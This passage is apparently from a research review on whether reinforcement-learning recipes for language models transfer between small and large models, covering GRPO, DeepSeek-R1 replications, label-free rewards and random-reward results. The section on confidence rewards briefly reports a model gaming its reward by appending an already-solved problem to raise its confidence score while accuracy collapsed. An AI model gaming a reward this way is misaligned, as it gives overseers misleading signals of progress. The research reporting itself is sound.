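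To test the categories, Foley and colleagues trained a reduced version of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of the usual training. Layer normalization gave a gain of about 2.3 and rotary encoding about 1.5. The rotary encoding result is close to the 1.44 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on a much smaller model with a different baseline, which is modest evidence that the gain stays about the same between those model sizes. FlashAttention, which reorganises the attention calculation to suit the chip's memory, cut training time by a quarter, but its gain was below 1 when the team estimated it from the number of operations.

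Combining all three gave a gain of just over 3x, slightly more than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found that the combined gain from their set of components was smaller than the product. Whether innovations reinforce or duplicate each other seems to depend on which ones a study combines, so estimating historical progress from separate measurements could overestimate or underestimate the total.

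The experiment provides little evidence about compute-dependent innovations. The model was too small for mixture of experts, and Foley and colleagues had to leave out sparse attention, which lets each token attend to only some earlier ones, because their version ran unreliably. The only one left to test was multi-query attention, which had a gain of 0.91.

### Whether large gains need large experiments

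One member of the team, Josephson (2025), went further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, arguing that the biggest past advances could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions and took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He was addressing the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms very quickly without additional hardware. If the most valuable ideas look unpromising in small experiments, a shortage of compute would slow the explosion.

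A forum commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* objected that this confuses whether an innovation works as well on a small model as on a large one with whether researchers can discover it with small experiments. The commenter said only the second question matters for Josephson's argument, and noted that the final runs in the papers introducing the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention used around 10¹⁹ operations, about an hour on one modern chip and seven orders of magnitude below a frontier run. The transformer was already a huge improvement at very small scale.

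The objection is strong for the transformer. Foley and colleagues themselves estimated a 10- to 50-fold gain from runs of that size, and Gundlach and colleagues later found an advantage in runs a hundredth as large.

Multi-query attention is a less clear case. When a model generates text, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every attention head. Multi-query attention saves memory by making all heads share one set of keys and values. The commenter pointed out that nobody expects this to lower the training loss, which is what Foley and colleagues measured, and that the memory saved in a large model can be predicted with simple arithmetic. The original 2019 results support this point, since the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds in models that Foley and colleagues describe as small. The benefit may have been there from the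 start, when few people cared about it. However, the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes multi-query attention as worse than the original design for a fixed length of text, with later variants making up most of the difference.

The commenter conceded that these three are unusually large single advances, which are easier to spot in small experiments. The methods that laboratories now keep secret may be much harder to predict from small runs. Josephson had also acknowledged in the essay that experiments on dozens or hundreds of chips, small only by the standards of a leading laboratory, are probably enough to identify promising methods.

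*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The other half used more than that, though their inventors may not have needed it. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

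### Whether methods usually fail to transfer

In a second forum dispute, under the post *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, one commenter argued that running ten times as many small experiments would barely speed up AI research. The commenter wrote that tricks that work at small scale often fail at larger scales, and vice versa, because larger models have new properties.

Another commenter replied that both claims are mostly false in practice. The commenter argued that studies running old algorithms at modern scale and modern algorithms at old scale consistently find that the modern ones do better at both scales. The commenter admitted not having read those studies closely, and made an exception for experiments in using a trained model, such as testing whether it can play a particular game.

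The historical record mostly supports the reply for large-to-small transfer in pretraining. Adopted innovations are the right sample for this question, and nearly all those that Gundlach and colleagues tested still helped at 3.6 million parameters, if only slightly. The record is much weaker evidence for small-to-large transfer, because methods that failed on large models would not have been adopted. HybridNorm, for example, broke down at the larger size in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so a history of adopted methods would leave it out.

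The first commenter replied with the narrower claim that some tricks may help small models by fixing weaknesses that larger models don't have, while others may do almost nothing until a model is capable enough to use them. The commenter also guessed that the gap between old and new algorithms would be smaller at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues later found for the LSTM and the transformer.

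The commenter's main example was reinforcement learning on chains of thought, where a model as weak as GPT-2 would produce almost no correct answers to reward. The retrospective studies cannot test this because they measure progress by pretraining loss.

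## Reinforcement learning with checked answers across model sizes

In reinforcement learning with checked answers, a model can learn only from problems that it sometimes solves. A weak model almost never solves the hard problems that a strong model sometimes does, so a recipe that greatly improves the strong model can do nothing for the weak one. The size of the weak model's disadvantage follows from how the usual algorithm scores a model's attempts.

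### How group-based reinforcement learning works

Most experiments on this kind of training use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. An older algorithm, PPO, compares each attempt's score with the prediction of a second model, which is usually about as large as the one being trained. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it compares the scores of several attempts at the same question.

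For each question, the model writes G separate attempts, often 8 or 16. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward r, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so a correct attempt has more effect when correct attempts are rare. To limit the changes, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% in one update,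 and many recipes add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Apart from the drift penalty, the model learns nothing from the question, though it has used the compute to write eight answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a useful group, with at least one success and one failure, is

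1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Useful groups, G = 8 | Useful groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 99.7% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 15% |

Larger groups help, but only slowly. At a success rate of 0.001, a group would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of one correct answer. The last row shows that questions can also be too easy, a problem that strong models are more likely to have. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that leaving useless groups out of the batch raised the level at which performance settled, as did permanently dropping questions that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

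This difficulty predates GRPO. In STaR (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the cycle. This worked with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, but the smaller GPT-2 could not start the cycle, even in arithmetic.

### DeepSeek's failed runs on small models

DeepSeek made this kind of training famous with its reasoning model R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a first version, R1-Zero, the company applied GRPO to a base model with 671 billion parameters without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew to thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

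The team had started with much smaller models, a 7-billion-parameter dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers tended to become repetitive as they got longer, and the additional reasoning did not make them more accurate. The team then moved to a 32-billion-parameter dense model and to mixtures of experts with 230 and 671 billion parameters, and saw substantial gains. It concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model, and advised other researchers to test it on sufficiently large models.

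By this account, a researcher with access only to small models would have rejected an important recent training method. But the runs differed in pretraining data as well as size, because the 32-billion-parameter model came from Alibaba's Qwen family and the larger ones came from different generations of DeepSeek's own models. The account also includes no scores for the failed runs.

Reinforcement learning can work on a model with only 7 billion parameters, given suitable pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 updates. It then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this model because Qwen released it before OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, so it could not have learned from o1's outputs.

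DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning is the best way to make a smaller model reason. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps and fine-tuned another copy on 800,000 examples generated with R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
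| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation did better on every test, but it requires training a strong model first, so it benefited from all the compute that had gone into R1. Reinforcement learning still helped at this size, bringing the 32-billion-parameter model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. For anyone who wants a good small model, though, training it on the outputs of a large model that had been through reinforcement learning has been more useful than applying reinforcement learning to the small model directly.

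### Replications on smaller base models

Within two months of R1's release, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) published *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which reported gains on ten base models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used GRPO with eight attempts per question, the same hyperparameters for every model and only about 8,000 problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests and, separately, the AIME 2024 score averaged over 32 attempts.

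| Base model | Six-test average, before → after | AIME 2024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 18.5 → 36.1 | 0.1 → 4.2 |
| Mistral-v0.1-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 → 59.5 | 8.6 → 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
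| Qwen-2.5-14B | 43.2 → 56.8 | 3.4 → 14.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

The last column suggests one reason for DeepSeek's failures. DeepSeek used AIME as its main test, and four of these models still scored below 1% on it after training. One of them, DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, improved from 28.4% to 78.5% on GSM8K, which a team that looked only at AIME would have missed.

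Part of the gain on easy tests may have little to do with reasoning. Base models often ignore instructions or fail to stop, and a model that learns to end with a clear answer will score higher. Mistral-v0.1-7B probably learned little more than that, because its longer outputs were gibberish in mixed languages, similar to the repetition DeepSeek saw. Other models changed more. Mistral-Small-24B went from checking and backtracking in almost none of its answers to doing so in about half. It also became more accurate with one attempt than the base model was with the best of eight.

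Zeng and colleagues found that the difficulty of the training problems and the reward for format matter most for weak models. They sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard sets, and found that training fails if the set is too hard for the model, as the formula for useful groups would predict. Requiring a format, such as putting the answer in a box, penalised weak models for correct solutions in the wrong form and lowered the level of performance they could reach. DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero gave format the same weight as correctness. If the company also used that reward in its small runs, the reward may have made those runs worse.

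There seems to be a threshold for learning from checked answers, but it depends on the difficulty of the problems as much as on the model. A 0.5-billion-parameter model can learn from grade-school arithmetic but learns almost nothing from AIME-level problems.

Not all of the other well-known replications bear on this question. Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025), like SimpleRL-Zoo, started from Qwen base models. DeepScaleR (2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. That model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 before any reinforcement learning of its own, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B averaged 0.1% before training and 4.2% after it. If every training problem had the same success rate as AIME, 93% of groups of eight would be useful for the distilled model and 0.8% for the base model. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the contrast is smaller in practice. Success with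 a distilled model shows that reinforcement learning can refine reasoning at 1.5 billion parameters, but leaves open whether it can produce such reasoning from scratch at that size.

### Reasoning habits that the base model brings

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and Singh (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, with the same reinforcement learning. The Qwen model improved substantially, while the Llama model soon stopped improving.

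The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the desired answer. Qwen already had these habits before reinforcement learning, but Llama lacked them. After fine-tuning on examples of the habits, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance under reinforcement learning. Llama also matched Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web text filtered to contain more of these habits. The OctoThinker experiment described earlier, in which one recipe helped Qwen and failed on Llama, suggests the same cause.

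The habits are probably helpful but not strictly required. Zeng and colleagues trained models without such preparation, yet checking became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B during training. Not every kind of preparation helps. When they first fine-tuned a model on conventional sets of worked solutions, it explored less during reinforcement learning and ended up worse.

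Model family can matter even when size hardly differs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, from Google, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tasks in other subjects one improved while the other got worse. A small proxy from the target's own family is therefore safer than one from another family, though sharing a family doesn't raise a small model's low success rate.

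### Forecasting a longer run or a larger model

For a fixed recipe, results can be quite regular across sizes. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* defines the loss L as the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, and fits

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), where k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters and C the training compute. E sets the starting level, and k measures how efficiently the model learns. K is the most that k can reach, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. A model nine times as large as N₀ reaches 90% of K, so increasing its size further adds little efficiency. Fitted to Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the formula closely predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. A separate fit to Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters worked equally well.

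This is encouraging for small-to-large transfer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning improves factual recall in models of up to 72 billion parameters. But neither result helps much in choosing between recipes. The scaling study used only one GRPO recipe, so it could not show whether a change that helps the 0.5-billion-parameter model would also help the 72-billion-parameter one.

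*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* does compare recipes, mostly on a single model with 8 billion parameters. The project used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. It describes each recipe with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after compute C, and R₀ is that share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches under the recipe, M is the compute at which R has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply R rises around that point.

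An invented example shows how early results can mislead. Suppose a model starts at a score of 0.20. Recipe X has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches its halfway point after 1,000 hours, while recipe Y has a ceiling of 0.60 and needs 3,000 hours, with B = 1.5 for both. After 1,000 hours, X is at 0.35 and Y at 0.26. After 30,000 hours, X is at 0.50 and Y at 0.59. A researcher might predict this reversal by fitting the whole curve, but not by comparing only the current scores.

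The team tested the method by fitting a curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run on the 8-billion model and then continuing the run to 100,000. The later results stayed close to the curve. The same was true for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture of experts, where the team fitted the first 16,000 hours and continued to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so the method cannot reliably separate recipes whose ceilings differ by less than that. It also doesn't work for very short runs, because the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours, when progress does not yet follow the curve.

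These forecasts go from less compute to more compute on the same model. A laboratory that wants to use a small model to choose a recipe for a large one also has to assume that the recipes' ceilings will rank in the same order as the model grows. Cheng and colleagues found that, even on the same model, how well fitted curves predict performance later in training varies with the mix of training problems and the subject tested.

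*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) predicts the result of reinforcement learning without a small model, using answers that the target model gives before any such training. For seven models, it predicted MATH-500 scores with an average error of 4.2 percentage points, without using results from the target's own reinforcement learning on that test. In SimpleRL-Zoo, training raised MATH-500 scores by 9 to 29 points, so predictions with an error of 4 points are accurate enough for judging whether training is worthwhile, but not for choosing between two good recipes.

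### Whether recipes keep their order

The most direct test of proxies is to try several recipes at two sizes and compare the rankings. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared five random hyperparameter settings on Qwen models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.90, so only one neighbouring pair changed places. Random rankings would agree at least this well about 4% of the time. The agreement is probably real, but five settings on one set of grade-school problems are limited evidence.

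Despite the correlation, the settings that most affected performance, such as the learning rate, generally carried over less well than those that had little effect. For example, learning rates above 0.000005 could work well on the small model but cause overfitting on the large one.

Proxies can still be worth using because their trials are so much faster. An average trial with the small model took 0.59 hours, compared with 8.8 hours for a full trial on the 7-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues ran their search for 48 hours with the proxy and 48 hours without it. Trying many more settings made up for the proxy's mistakes, and the large model reached 88.2% on GSM8K with the settings found using the proxy, against 86.9% with those found without it.

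Changes to the training algorithm may be harder to rank. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and reports a complete reversal of the rankings. SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance, rose from last among the main methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7%, to first at 7 billion, with 85.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions fell from second place to last, with 76.4% at 7 billion.

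Most of this reversal may come from the scoring, which counts an answer only if it has the required form. With a more lenient way of finding the answer in the text, SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters falls by 4.9 points and that of ordinary fine-tuning rises by 3.9, leaving them almost tied at about 80.9% and 80.3%. The experiment also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because Li tested the GRPO-type methods only at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The best of them led at 1.5 billion with 58.0%, but these runs don't show where it would have placed at 7 billion.

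In the same small runs, a GRPO variant called CISPO scored 0.2% at 0.5 billion parameters and 5.2% at 1.5 billion, far below the untrained models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* chose a method with the same name as the best of three at 8 billion parameters. The two versions seem to differ in their details, so the small study's implementation or settings may have caused the failure. Either way, a team that judged CISPO by the small runs would have discarded a method that worked well at 8 billion parameters.

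Some studies found a benefit that appeared only at the larger size. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) trained models to reorder lists of recommended items. One reward counted only whether the right item came first, and a graded reward also gave partial credit for placing it near the top. At 1.7 billion parameters, the two rewards led to practically equal scores, 0.232 and 0.231. At 8 billion, the graded reward led to 0.277 and the simple one to 0.232, a statistically significant difference. A test on the smaller model alone would have shown no reason to use the graded reward. The study covers only one task and two sizes, but it is a clear example of an effect that grows with model size, since only the reward differed within each size.

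*Composition-RL* (2026) combines existing problems into new, harder ones. Compared with training on the original problems, this improved mathematics results by 3.6, 4.8 and 6.1% for three dense models of increasing size up to 14 billion parameters, and by 14.3% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. The formula for useful groups probably explains why the larger models gained more. If a strong model solves each of two problems 95% of the time, only 34% of groups of eight are useful. If it has to solve both, its success rate drops to about 90% and the share of useful groups rises to 56%. For a weak model, combining problems could easily make them too hard. The 14.3% gain is hard to interpret, though, because the 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token and scored lower overall than the 14-billion one.

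In the large 8-billion-parameter study, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with an older recipe. With the team's final recipe, the change made little difference to the 8-billion model, so the team could have removed it for simplicity. But the same recipe did better with the higher precision on Llama 4 Scout. The team kept the change, reasoning that a component that seems redundant in one setting may prevent instability in another.

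A method that learns faster is easily mistaken for one that reaches a better final result, even in tests on one small model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces an alternative to GRPO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it reached 50% on GSM8K about ten steps earlier than GRPO, but both methods finished at roughly 85 to 87%. Stopping the experiment early would have exaggerated the benefit. The early lead might matter more or less on a larger model.

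### Adding a small model's gains to a larger one

Researchers can also try to transfer what a small model has learned to a larger one. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning the base model is already capable of. They took 50 solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning and checked whether base models would have chosen the same next token at each point. At all three sizes they tested, the base model's choice matched more than 95% of the time. The mismatches were mostly at tokens that begin a check, a correction or a new approach.

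That 5% may understate the change, because much of any text is easy to predict, and 5% of a 1,000-token solution is still 50 different choices. Cheng and colleagues looked at whole strategies instead. After reinforcement learning, their Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The base model might have produced some of these with more attempts, so training may only have made rare strategies more common.

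RAST works while the models are generating text and changes no weights in the large model. It runs three models side by side and combines the scores they give each candidate token:

combined score = large base model + λ · (small trained model − small base model)

The difference in brackets is the effect of reinforcement learning on the small model, and λ sets how strongly to apply it. The researchers used λ = 1 throughout. Suppose the large model has only two candidates, "so" with a score of 3 and "wait" with a score of 1. It would choose "wait" 12% of the time. If training lowered the small model's score for "so" by 0.5 and raised its score for "wait" by 2.5, the combined scores would be 2.5 and 3.5, and the chance of "wait" would rise to 73%.

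In the main test, RAST applied shifts from three small Qwen models to the 32-billion-parameter base model. The percentages in brackets are RAST's gain as a share of the gain from training the large model directly.

| Source of the shift | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (32-billion base model) | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| 1.5-billion model | 73.7 (40%) | 12.5 (38%) |
| 7-billion model | 79.0 (82%) | 16.4 (54%) |
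| 14-billion model | 80.7 (95%) | 18.3 (62%) |
| Reinforcement learning on the 32-billion model itself | 81.3 | 27.6 |

So a considerable part of the effect of reinforcement learning carries over to a larger model, and more carries over from a model closer in size. The result from the 1.5-billion-parameter model may understate how well the method works, because the prompt did not match the one used in that model's training. Much less of the gain carried over on AIME than on the easier test. The method also worked outside the Qwen family, though it helped less on hard problems. With a shift from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the 70-billion-parameter base model's score rose from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K and from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH-500.

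The recovery rates overstate the practical benefit, because the small trained models are already good on their own. The trained 7-billion-parameter model alone scores 76.3% on MATH-500 and 15.6% on AIME. Adding the 32-billion model raises these scores to 79.0% and 16.4%, but requires running three models for every token. With the trained 14-billion model, the scores improve from 78.2% to 80.7% on MATH-500 and from 14.4% to 18.3% on AIME. RAST saves the expense of training the large model, but on these two tests the small trained model alone achieves most of the performance.

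*Proxy OPD* (2026) removes the need to run three models by using the small model's shift as a training signal for the large one. The small model still has to find the better behaviour by trial and error, so problems it never solves add nothing to that signal.

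## Reinforcement learning without known answers

In reinforcement learning with checked answers, a model learns nothing from a problem if it fails every attempt. Label-free reinforcement learning is riskier for weak models because it takes the reward from the model's own output. This removes the need to collect answers, but the model may learn something false from a problem it can't solve.

### Rewarding agreement

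The best-known version rewards attempts that agree with each other. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model write 64 attempts at each question and treated the most common final answer as correct. Attempts with that answer earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0, and the model was then trained with GRPO as usual. TTRL stands for "test-time reinforcement learning", because the model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers.

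Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and a model makes eight attempts. Four give 12, two give 10, one gives 9 and one gives 15. The four correct attempts earn the reward because 12 is the most common answer, so training makes 12 more likely. If four attempts give 10 and only two give 12, training makes 10 more likely and the other answers, including 12, less likely.

Part of the TTRL team later worked out how such a lead grows. If p is the share of attempts with the majority answer, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that training fully on one round of votes would raise it to

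p′ = p·k / (p·k + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. A real update goes only part of the way. If each round had the effect of k = 2, the majority answer's share would rise from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%. In the second case, where the majority is wrong, the correct answer would fall from 25% to 17%, 10% and 6%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and uses an outside tool to correct popular wrong answers.

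Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong vote often does little harm. On AIME 2024, the initial votes of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the winning answer and correctly earned 0.

This defence is weaker than the 92% makes it seem. If two of eight attempts share a wrong answer and the other six are wrong in different ways, six of the eight rewards are correct, but training makes only the shared wrong answer more likely.

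Zuo and colleagues also report that TTRL works better on larger models. Averaged over four tests, it raised scores by 17.5 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and 23.8 for the 7-billion one. Among general Qwen models, the gain was 14.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 18.7 at 32 billion. But on MATH-500, the smaller mathematics model gained more (40.3 points against 36.7). The 32-billion model also scored slightly lower than the 7-billion one before TTRL, probably because of something other than mathematical ability, perhaps the form of its answers.

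### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor, introduced by Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, needs no vote. It scores each attempt by the model's confidence while writing it:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's probability distribution for the next token, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL measures how much the two differ. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. GRPO uses these scores as rewards.

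Rewarding a model for its own confidence could work if models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. With this reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH-500, compared with 63.6% when trained with known answers. But a confidence score is easy to exploit. When a fixed copy of the original model did the scoring, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to append an extra problem that it had already solved. This raised its confidence score while its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current version of the model prevented this.

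### The same methods from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on four sizes of Qwen2.5 base model, using the same training setup. The table gives the models' MATH-500 scores. The last column gives scores for a repaired version of the majority reward, described below.

| Model size | Before training | Known answers | Majority reward (TTRL) | Confidence reward (Intuitor) | Repaired majority reward |
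|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 32.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 54.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 59.6 | 64.4 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 74.0 |

At 7 billion parameters, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding known answers. At 0.5 billion, it destroyed the model's ability to do the test, while rewarding known answers raised the score by 10.4 points. Roy and colleagues found that early in training, the smallest model's groups of attempts often contained no correct answer, so the majority answer had to be wrong.

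Confidence was the less reliable reward on easy problems. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, Intuitor lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 26.4% to 0.7% and the 3-billion model's from 73.3% to 26.6%. Even the 7-billion model lost about 3 percentage points.

### A starting score of 3.8

The 1.5-billion-parameter model had by far the lowest starting score on MATH-500, 3.8, and the majority reward raised it to 53.6. If a low starting score meant voting would fail, this model should have collapsed before the 0.5-billion one.

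The most likely explanation is that the model could do the mathematics but did not answer in a form the test accepted. It already scored 55.3% on GSM8K. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the same base model answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 9.0% on MATH-500. After only ten updates with Intuitor, it scored 36.8%. The model could easily have learned to stop rambling and state a result from about 1,300 problems without answers, but it is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from them.

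Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in most of the seven popular reinforcement learning papers they checked. These papers reported much lower scores before training than the same models got in official or standardized tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. The largest gain in the table is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

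A more useful measure would be how often the model's most common answer is correct on the training problems. A researcher can check this on a small sample before training, and it distinguishes a model that can't solve the problems from one that only formats its answers badly.

### Repairing the method for the smallest model

Roy and colleagues made three changes to the majority reward. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty and trained on the easiest first. They gave no reward, positive or negative, when no two of the eight attempts agreed. They also had a language model write more practice problems, without answers, at chosen levels of difficulty.

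With these changes, the 0.5-billion model reached 32.8 on MATH-500, one point below its score after training with known answers. On GSM8K it reached 32.9%, while training with known answers left it slightly below its starting score. Easy problems help because a weak model's most common answer to them is more often right. However, something other than the small model has to judge difficulty and write the extra problems.

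It is less clear how much each change contributed. The score fell to 30.7 without the rule about agreement, 24.5 without the extra problems and 20.1 without the easy-to-hard order. Roy and colleagues seem to have removed the changes one after another. If so, the last version should be nearly the same as ordinary TTRL, but ordinary TTRL scored 0.0, and they do not explain the difference.

TTRL's failure at 0.5 billion parameters shows that one recipe fails with one set of problems. It doesn't rule out label-free training at that size, and most of the remedy here was choosing different problems. Model size still mattered a great deal, since the repaired small model finished far below the 7-billion-parameter model's starting score.

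The repair also helped less as models grew. Compared with ordinary TTRL, it added 32.8 points at 0.5 billion parameters but only 0.4 to 0.6 at the larger sizes. Someone who tested it only on the 7-billion-parameter model would have had little reason to keep it.

### Random rewards that raise scores

Roy and colleagues used only Qwen models, which turned out to be unusual models for testing rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

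| Attempts that earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Those with a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding a larger Qwen model's mathematics answers at random, regardless of whether they were correct, produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The same random reward did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and it helped smaller Qwen models less. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models retain more from pretraining that a random reward can bring out.

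They traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before any reinforcement learning, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right about 61% of the time with code and 35% or less without. Training raised the share of answers with code to over 90%, even with random rewards. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

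Random rewards can strengthen what a model already does often, because GRPO's 20% clipping limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to rise to 1.02 to reach the limit, which is impossible, while a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

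This explanation is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares it with two others. The first is that the Qwen model's training data had included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Consistent with this, the gains from random and wrong rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. The second explanation is that clipping is too weak to matter and that strong models of any family can gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that random rewards can also change OLMo models, depending on the checkpoint and the contents of the prompt.

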